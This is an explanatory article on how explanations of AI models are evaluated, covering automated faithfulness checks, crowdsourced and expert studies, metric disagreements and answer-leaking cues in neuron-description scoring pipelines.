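# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: automated checks, crowdsourced studies and expert studies, and how often to run each

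## What an explanation is tested for, and the three tiers of test

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that develops explanations, meaning any output that is supposed to tell a person why a model behaves as it does. Researchers have built many methods for producing them because a large neural network computes its outputs from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a particular output off those numbers. An explanation can be wrong about the model, and a correct one can still be of no help to its reader, so researchers test explanations as well as models. They can compute a score with no person involved, pay non-experts online to do a short task with the explanation, or watch people with the relevant skill use it in their real work.

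### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a data scientist suspects that an image model meant to detect tennis rackets responds to tennis players instead. This example, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, can illustrate each of the main kinds of explanation.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For the photograph, this gives a heat map that highlights the most important pixels. Many methods measure importance by how much the prediction differs from the prediction for a baseline input, such as an all-black image. Two methods with different baselines can therefore produce different maps of the same decision.

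A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have answered differently. Here it would be the same photograph with a small patch altered just enough to change the model's answer from "racket" to "no racket". If the patch covers the player but not the racket, this supports the data scientist's suspicion. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change.

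A neuron description is a short text describing what activates one internal unit or feature of a network. For example, one unit of the racket model might be described as "white sports clothing". Such a description explains a part of the model, whereas the heat map and the altered photograph each explain a single decision. To check it, a person can look at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and judge whether the text fits them. This is the most common use of human raters in the work that *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys.

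A natural-language explanation gives the reason in a sentence, such as that the person in the picture "is holding an oval frame with strings". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call a language model's account of its own output a self-explanation. Such accounts appeal largely because anyone can read them. The paper questions them because the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it arrived at those answers.

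### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

If the racket model responds to players, the sentence about the oval frame is convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading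 explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong. The question was about a racket, so a heat map that highlights the player looks like a mistake, but it would be faithful and just what the data scientist needs. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a task, and it varies independently of the other two.

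Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of this effect.

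An explanation can also pass a test of faithfulness without helping anyone understand the system. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a model's internal activations into text and another turns the text back into activations. An automated score measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals. The two components could in principle learn a code of nonsense words, each standing for some direction in the activation space. The score would then be high, but a human reader would learn nothing from the text.

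Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the gap between the properties that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. If they are right, even an expensive study of such judgements cannot replace an automated test of faithfulness. People can still take part in a test in other ways. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the ways to measure how closely an explanation reproduces the model's decisions, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The score depends on whether the prediction matches the real output, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

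In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers trained image models with extra objectives meant to steer them towards the right evidence. Two of the objectives improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity, a common synonym for faithfulness. Another could make the models more robust to misleading cues while lowering the fidelity of their explanations. A gain on one property was therefore poor evidence of a gain on another, at least in that controlled setting.

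Faithfulness comes in degrees, and since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers rely on proxies whose results differ between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring it as an open problem. Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terminology may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Usefulness depends on what the explanation is for. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly hold that an auditor needs to understand the system and have faithful explanations, while the joint performance of person and machine hardly matters for an audit. To test an explanation meant to help someone improve a model, they would compare the corrections people make with and without it.

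### The taxonomy of 2017

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way to sort these tests, which divides them into three kinds by how much human involvement each requires.

Functionally-grounded evaluation, the automated check, involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a linear model, and computes it. Using a language model instead of a person to rate explanations also belongs in this tier, even if its ratings resemble human ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

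Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different answer. Lay people can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit from a larger pool and do not have to pay highly trained specialists. The studies are usually crowdsourced on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They suit general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure.

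Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real people doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and the researcher measures whether they make fewer errors. This tier corresponds to the expert study, also called intensive human-in-the-loop evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays, which would be tested by radiologists because they are its end users.

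The correspondence is loose because the taxonomy combines who takes part with how real the task is, and a researcher can choose these separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim already loosen it by counting domain experts on a simpler or partial task as application-grounded. Experts can do tasks that are simpler still. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers experienced in interpretability rated descriptions of 40 internal features on five-point scales. One agreed with the automated score on 38 features and the other on 37 about whether a description was plausible enough to pass. This agreement covers only plausibility, because neither rater had to use the descriptions for any work. *XALIGN* (2026) falls in between. Domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset, and the paper claims only that this is "closest to" application-grounded evaluation.

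Crowd workers can do real tasks. Buçinca and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers class the study as application-grounded because ordinary eaters are the intended users of such a tool, although the study took each worker about ten minutes and paid 5 dollars. In a companion study, workers from the same platform saw the same meals but predicted the AI's decision instead. Most of the workers who made predictions preferred explanations by example, while most of those who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. This is an early sign that results from a cheaper tier of test may poorly predict results from a more expensive one.

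An "expert" can be an interpretability researcher or a specialist in the domain where the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an explanation that is clear to one group may be opaque to the other. A useful description of a study therefore states what its participants are expert in, as well as what they had to do.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A paper that offers a better way to optimise a formal definition of interpretability needs only functionally-grounded measures. A paper about a particular application should test its method in that application, or at least in a human experiment on a closely related task. Applying the rule to common claims about explanations gives pairings like these.

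| Claim | Lowest tier able to support it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation reflects what the model computes | Automated check | Ratings by people measure plausibility instead |
| The method gives shorter or more stable explanations than its rivals | Automated check | Whether people benefit is a separate claim |
| Lay people find the explanation clear or convincing | Crowdsourced study | The result may not hold for specialists |
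| People can predict the model's output from the explanation | Crowdsourced study | Success at prediction need not improve decisions |
| The explanation helps the general public with an everyday decision | Crowdsourced study | Participants must make the decision themselves |
| Specialists find the explanation convincing | Expert study, with a short rating task | The ratings do not show that it helps them |
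| The explanation helps specialists do their work | Expert study on the real task or a close copy | The comparison needs a group without the explanation |

The last row is somewhat stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim, who would accept an experiment with people on a related task as support for a claim about an application. One reason is that a doctor can catch an error that a layperson misses. Another is that Buçinca and colleagues found that changing only the task reversed the result.

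A claim that an explanation is useful can rest on several kinds of measurement, which are not interchangeable. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire records, from actual understanding, which the researcher has to test. They also distinguish trust from reliance, which is whether people follow the system's advice. A participant may report that everything is clear and then follow a wrong recommendation.

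The tiers differ in what they demand of a researcher as well as in what they can support.

| | Automated check | Crowdsourced study | Expert study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: mostly computing time | Moderate: small payments to many people | High: skilled people's working hours |
| Delay | Short, and easy to repeat after each change | Longer: study design, ethical approval, recruitment | Longest: suitable participants are scarce and busy |
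| Noise | Low for a fixed model, higher where outputs vary from run to run | High for each participant, but a large sample averages much of it out | High overall, because samples are small |
| Closeness to real use | Remote | Partial, and closer if the task is a real decision | Close |

A score in the first column can have low noise and still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues treat automated checks of faithfulness as a first sanity check, which can rule out bad methods before anyone pays for a study with people. Stumpf and colleagues likewise want to know that an explanation is mathematically sound before users see it. This is in slight tension with Doshi-Velez and Kim's preference for proxies that human experiments have already validated. The two positions are compatible if researchers count a failed check against a method from the start, but treat a passed check as evidence of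 usefulness only after someone has shown that the score tracks performance on a task. *Position* (2026) criticises researchers for often optimising faithfulness scores without checking whether they correlate with any practical benefit.

The 2017 paper gives no guidance on how often to run each kind of test. Its closing recommendations are the rule about claims and a request that researchers describe their work in common terms: how the problem is incompletely specified, the level of the evaluation, and which features of the task and method matter. Both are advice for writing a single paper, and neither helps a team that changes its method every week decide which tests to repeat after each change.

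### How rarely researchers test with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count of human tests. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, which they take as a sign that the paper makes claims about human explainability. They read those 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of the method with people. The results section correctly gives this as 54%, but the discussion gives 56%. The headline figure of 0.7% comes from dividing the 128 by all 18,254.

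The 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the true share. A paper that tested its method with people still counts as having no human test if its title and abstract contain none of the search phrases, and "user study" is not one of those phrases. Buçinca and colleagues ran three studies with people, but their abstract contains none of the phrases. Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and note that even a tenfold correction would raise the share only to 7%. Some of the smaller surveys they cite found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users, and Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Miller and colleagues, however, found none in 23 workshop papers from 2017. For papers at leading conferences, the true share is probably closer to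 one in five than to one in a hundred.

Many of the tests that were run were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even though the intended users might be pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three domain experts. Some studies only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Expert studies in particular remain scarce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes application-grounded evaluations of attribution methods as rare, but often the most relevant to decisions. Researchers who write neuron descriptions test with people less often than those in related areas of language processing, according to the 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

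## Running automated checks

Few papers test explanations with people, so much of the published evidence about explanation methods comes from automated checks. *How to measure the quality of explanations of AI predictions*, an article from the Slovak research institute KInIT, gives a practical reason for relying on them: nobody could run a human experiment for every combination of method and task.

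An automated check computes a score from a model and a set of explanations. The score means little until the researcher has run the same check on worthless explanations, such as random ones.

### Removing and keeping the important words

The most common checks of a feature attribution for text are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven datasets. Both apply to a rationale, the set of words that an explanation marks as important. If the explanation gives every word a score, the researcher takes the highest-scoring words as the rationale. Writing p for the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, the formulas are:

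comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model needed the words it selects, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words were nearly enough to produce the answer.

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive with probability 0.90. Without the top-ranked words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only those words, it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The researcher then removes the same number of random words and gets 0.70, a baseline drop of 0.20. Since removing random words lowers the probability by about 0.20, only the remaining 0.35 of comprehensiveness can be credited to the explanation's choice of words. Sufficiency needs its own baseline, calculated by keeping the same number of random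 words.

The result depends on how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in each dataset. They also averaged the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to avoid relying on a single arbitrary cut-off.

Their results show why the baseline matters. On film reviews, LIME, a method that estimates importance from the model's answers to many altered copies of the input, had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.187, about three times the 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of sentence pairs averaging only 16 tokens, attention weights (numbers inside the model that many researchers had read as importance scores) had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, but random scores reached 0.081, so deleting words at random produced most of the same effect. On sufficiency,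 where lower is better, attention weights scored 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. Real and random rankings barely differed where the model performed poorly at its task, so the check is most informative for a model that performs well.

These checks take little compute. Each deletion level takes two extra runs of the model, one without the rationale and one with only the rationale, so five levels take ten runs. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their random baseline over ten draws, which adds a hundred runs per text, ten times as many as the check itself. Deleting each token in turn instead would take 774 runs for a film review of average length in their data.

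For images, researchers usually plot deletion and insertion curves. The deletion curve tracks the model's score for its original class as pixels are replaced in order of importance, and a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve tracks the same score as the pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image, and a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number per method.

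### Randomising the model's weights

A heat map may look sensible because it traces the outlines of objects in the photograph, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The researcher computes a heat map for a trained model, replaces the weights of the model's top layer with random values, and computes the map again. The researcher then randomises the lower layers one by one until nothing the model learned remains, comparing the new map with the original at each stage, for example by the rank correlation between their pixel scores. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learned.

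In the experiment, guided backpropagation and a method built on it failed. Guided backpropagation traces a prediction back to the pixels and discards negative signals along the way. Both methods produced nearly the same maps for a trained network and a random one, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed.

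The result of a randomisation check can depend on how researchers compare the maps. Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many of the model's layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed high when they ignored the sign of each pixel's score. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Researchers should therefore report both correlations and not rely on looking at the maps.

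Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that randomises the training labels instead of the weights. They trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared explanations of its predictions with those for a model trained on the true labels. This test requires a full training run, whereas randomising weights needs no training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, so a method that fails on one dataset may pass on another. Guided backpropagation passed on images composed of several objects, only one of which determined the label. A pass is even weaker evidence than a failure because it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass perfectly.

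In automated checks, recomputing every explanation at every stage takes the most computation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* measured faithfulness on 1,000 images but ran its randomisation and robustness checks on only 100 because they required too much computation.

### Validity, proximity and sparsity of counterfactuals

A researcher can test a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the changed input. Validity is the share of explanations for which the model's answer changes. If the answer changes for 95 of 100 explanations, validity is 0.95. If an explanation specifies a particular new answer, it counts as valid only when the model gives that answer.

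Proximity measures how far the changed input lies from the original. For a table of numbers, a common choice is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and add up the results. A smaller total means a closer counterfactual. Sparsity is the number of features that changed, and fewer is usually better because the explanation is easier to understand.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan. The typical spread is 12,000 for income and 8,000 for debt. One counterfactual raises the applicant's income by 6,000, a distance of 6,000/12,000 = 0.5. Another raises income by 3,000 and cuts debt by 2,000, a distance of 3,000/12,000 + 2,000/8,000 = 0.5. If the model grants the loan in both cases, the two are equally valid and equally close, but the first is sparser because it changes only one feature.

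Checking validity takes one run of the model per explanation, and the other two measures take none, so scoring counterfactuals takes far less computation than finding them. A suitable baseline is the nearest training example for which the model gives the other answer. This example is always valid, so a method that cannot find a closer counterfactual adds little. Another baseline is to change features at random until the answer flips.

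An explanation can score well on all these measures and still be useless. An image model may change its answer after an alteration too faint for anyone to see, and a counterfactual for a loan applicant may require them to be younger, which is impossible. Averages can also make a method look better than it is if it returns counterfactuals only for easy inputs, so a comparison of proximity should use only the inputs for which every method succeeded.

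### Simulation, detection and fuzzing for neuron descriptions

A correct description of a neuron should let a reader predict when the neuron becomes active. Researchers automate this test by having a language model make the predictions, which differs from having it rate the description's quality as a reader would.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the language model receives a description such as "names of months" and some passages of text. For every token it predicts how active the unit will be. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations (p) and the real ones (a), over all tokens of all passages together:

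r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the language model can answer on a scale of 0 to 10 whatever the unit's actual range. Simulation is the most detailed of these checks because it tests both where the unit is active and how strongly.

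Detection and fuzzing, from Paulo and colleagues, replace the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the language model judges whether an excerpt contains anything that fits the description. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in the excerpt fit the description. Fuzzing can therefore expose a description that identifies the right passages but the wrong words within them.

The score for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on excerpts where the unit is active and the accuracy on excerpts where it is inactive. If the language model judges 8 of 10 active and 7 of 10 inactive excerpts correctly, balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading when the groups differ in size. With 20 active and 5 inactive excerpts, a model that always answers "yes" gets a plain accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

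*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compares the costs of simulation and detection. Published estimates for a language model with 70 billion parameters, at 100 excerpts per feature, are about $3,600 for simulating 100,000 features and $588 for detection. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text, would cost $931 for simulation and $58 for detection at its simplest setting. Even the most expensive option costs less than four cents per feature, so a team can score every feature in a network, which would not be feasible with human raters.

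A good score doesn't guarantee that the description captures what the unit does. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a description can simulate well and still miss the unit's causal role in the model. Chen also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that such metrics give good scores even for features of transformers with random weights, so the lesson of the weight-randomisation test also applies to neuron descriptions.

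### Baselines for each check

Scoring a random attribution shows how much of an explanation's score comes from disturbing the input at all. Scoring a blank description shows how well the scorer does without any information about the feature. A shuffled description, taken from a different feature, has the usual style and length and lacks only the match with the feature being tested, so it is often the fairest comparison.

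Blanking out a description can understate how well a scorer could do without one. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from descriptions and excerpts. It kept only 12% of its score when he blanked out the description, but the same network trained from the start without descriptions reached 83% of the full score. Blanking hurt the first network mostly because it had not been trained on blanks, so the drop was weaker evidence than it seemed that the network depended on the text.

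| Check | Baselines to report beside it | Main scoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Random word rankings on the same texts, averaged over several draws | Two model runs per deletion level, and as many again for each random draw |
| Insertion and deletion curves | Random heat maps; the model's answer to a blank image | One model run per step of each curve |
| Weight randomisation | An edge detector or another map that ignores the model | A new explanation for every input at every stage |
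| Validity, proximity, sparsity | The nearest real example with the other answer; random changes | One model run per counterfactual |
| Simulation | Blank and shuffled descriptions; the best rule that uses only token position or passage order | About 3.6 cents per feature with a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Detection and fuzzing | Shuffled descriptions; for fuzzing, also the best rule that uses only the marks | About 0.6 cents per feature for detection |

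### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion-based checks assume that the model's score falls because information was removed. The score may also fall because a text with holes or a photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raised this problem for text, where evaluations usually delete words or replace them with a fixed value.

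*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) reports that altering random pixels often made models switch to unrelated classes, even though most of each picture was still easy to recognise. In its comparison of attribution methods, deleting pixels often failed to separate real heat maps from random ones on all four models tested. The usual checks also ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional models. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it scored well because its maps are scattered, and altering scattered pixels confuses the model more.

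One proposed check replaces the regions that a map marks as important with realistic content. An image generator repaints between 10% and 50% of the picture to suit the model's second-choice class, and the check records whether the model's answer changes to that class. This separated real maps from random ones much better. However, the result also depends on the generator, so the test covered only classes that the generator could draw.

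The choice of replacement for the deleted pixels can also determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The paper proves that this happens even for a linear model, where integrated gradients and several related methods get the best possible deletion score if the replacement is zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it if the replacement is uniform noise. A researcher could therefore choose a replacement that favors a particular method.

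The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from the training data. A method does well if the first few pixels it selects bring the image back towards something the model recognises, almost regardless of the replacement. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to normal.

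Three signs of the problem are easy to check for: random maps score about as well as real ones, the ranking changes with the replacement, or the model gives a confident answer to an image that contains only the replacement. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) produced high confidence from completely black inputs. It also optimised heat maps directly for the insertion score and found that the score stayed high after the internal features behind the model's original answer were removed. A high insertion score therefore does not show that the model reached its answer in the same way as before.

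Checks of language model attributions have a related problem, because they may remove more information under one attribution method than under another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this penalises some methods unfairly, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss of information.

### Metrics that rank methods differently

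Two sound checks can still rank the same two explanations differently on faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They use infidelity alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output changes predicted from an attribution for altered inputs and the changes that actually occur.

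The model uses four features and outputs a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each explanation below scores the four features, and the two with the highest scores form its rationale.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
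|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one check. The explanation that lists the four drops exactly has a perfect infidelity score but the worst result on the other two checks. This is because the features interact, so the effects of removing them one at a time do not determine the effect of removing two together. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1.

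Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully specified as a requirement, and that researchers must justify how they specify it by what the explanation claims and where people will use it. Comprehensiveness suits a claim that the model relied on certain words, sufficiency suits a claim that those words were enough to produce the output, and infidelity suits a claim about how much the output would change if the input changed. In their case study of the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, the setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but did not settle others.

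The disagreement also appears with real models. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows rankings that differ between insertion, deletion and two other metrics. It also reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution, can beat leading methods on existing metrics. Some checks favour a method by design. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a check of whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, so any method that guarantees this sum always passes.

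*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without a known correct attribution, most metrics show only how a method compares with other methods. To guard against picking whichever metric gives a convenient result, a researcher can choose the main metric before seeing any results and then report the others, including those that reverse the ranking.

### Scores obtainable without reading the explanation

Chen's study shows a different failure, in which the test items reveal their own answers. He examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of model features and their descriptions. He randomly sampled 500 features of GPT-2, a small language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on few inputs. The sample had 1,001 runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

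The site's software had cut each active excerpt as a window of 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so activity peaked on the ninth, or centre, token in 91.3% of them. The marks nearly always included that token in active excerpts and almost never did in inactive ones. Chen therefore wrote a rule that ignored both the description and the text and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

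He found similar cues in other public pipelines, though their form varied.

| Test items | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language-model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, fuzzing | "Yes" if the centre token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same items | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 features on Neuronpedia, fuzzing (27 runs) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
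| Items built with the open-source tool delphi, fuzzing | "Yes" if one particular token carries no mark | 0.978 | No stored scores |
| 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI, simulation | Active throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |
| Chen's own excerpts, 49 features, simulation | Best single position for all features | 0.015 | 0.331 (Jev) |

The fuzzing figures are balanced accuracies and the simulation figures are correlations, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The 0.979 is also less certain than it looks, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked and Chen had to rebuild the marks from code whose version he inferred. When he assumed random positions for the marks in inactive excerpts, the centre rule scored 0.880 and its lead was no longer statistically clear. The result for the rule based on the number of marks is firmer because it does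 not depend on their positions. Inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

Chen devised the rule for OpenAI's neurons after looking at the data. The files list each neuron's most active passages first, but GPT-4 never received that order, so it cannot have used it.

There is little evidence on whether the language models exploited any of these cues. The centre cue conflicted with the right answer in only 16 items per scorer, and the models mostly got those right. Their accuracy tended to be higher, though, on features where the number of marks was more revealing. Chen also scored 49 features with Jev, once on the stored excerpts and once on new ones without the position cue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the new excerpts also differed in length and composition. The ranking of the features changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.732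 between the two sets. A preregistered test did not show that the cue had reordered the features, but with one scorer and 49 features it could have missed a partial reordering. For now, there is more reason to doubt the level of a published score than the order of features within one pipeline.

Chen's remedy for the position cue is to cut excerpts so that the peak can fall anywhere. For the marks, he proposes giving inactive excerpts marks drawn from the same distribution as those in active ones. He proves that any rule using only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, but he did not build such a test set. He also asks researchers to report each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description, on the same items. A score counts as evidence about the description only if it beats that rule's score and if shuffling the descriptions brings it down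 to the rule's level or below. On the new excerpts, shuffling the descriptions lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.194 to 0.019.

Simulation needs one more precaution, because a scorer can get a good correlation just by predicting which passages are active. On OpenAI's neurons, a predictor given only each passage's true average activation, with no token-level information, scored 0.288, well above GPT-4. Chen therefore splits the correlation into between-passage and within-passage parts. Of Jev's correlation of 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages, where the scorer had to pick out the right tokens.

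## Running a crowdsourced study

A high simulation score shows only that a language model can predict a unit's activity from its description. A crowdsourced study is the cheapest way to find out whether people can too. Running one involves choosing a task and items, working out how many judgements to collect, deciding whom to recruit and what to pay, running a pilot, and settling the analysis before collecting the real data.

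Most of the studies described here recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon permanently closed on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). The studies' designs work on any similar platform, but their prices and error rates may not carry over.

### Choosing the task

Most studies use one of four tasks.

| Task | What the worker does | What the result measures | Main weakness |
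|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of several explanations or answers | Accuracy, if one option is correct; otherwise preference | A preferred explanation may be no use |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation | Accuracy at predicting the model | The explanation may give the answer away |
| Counterfactual simulation | Reads an explanation of one decision and predicts what the model would do with a changed input | Whether the worker can apply the explanation to a new case | Slower and harder |
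| Rating | Scores an explanation on a scale, for example for clarity | Plausibility or satisfaction | No answer is wrong |

Forward simulation needs a comparison group that sees the inputs without explanations, because people can often guess a model's output. If workers predict a film-review classifier's output correctly 80% of the time unaided and 84% of the time with explanations, the explanations raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Even that gain may be spurious, because an explanation such as "the reviewer loved the acting" reveals that the model answered "positive", and a worker can repeat the answer without learning anything about the model. Counterfactual simulation reduces this problem because workers predict the model's answer for a changed input, which the explanation doesn't state.

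*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) collected both performance measures and ratings. Its explanations were decision sets, short lists of if-then rules, which supposedly came from a system that recommended food or medicine to aliens. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could vary the explanation's length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often a condition recurred. Participants made a recommendation from the rules (simulation), checked a given recommendation (verification), or said whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation was right (counterfactual). After each answer, and before learning whether it was correct, they rated how hard the explanation was to use.

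Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. Counterfactual questions usually took longest and were answered correctly less often than simulation questions. But no change to the explanations significantly affected accuracy, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the effects on response time. Lage and colleagues think harder explanations slowed people down without making them err because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed.

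Participants mostly gave better ratings to the explanations they responded to faster. This is mild evidence in favour of ratings, though Lage and colleagues point out that crowd workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which may be why they liked the quicker explanations. The ratings added little information to the response times, which also measured the size of the effect in seconds.

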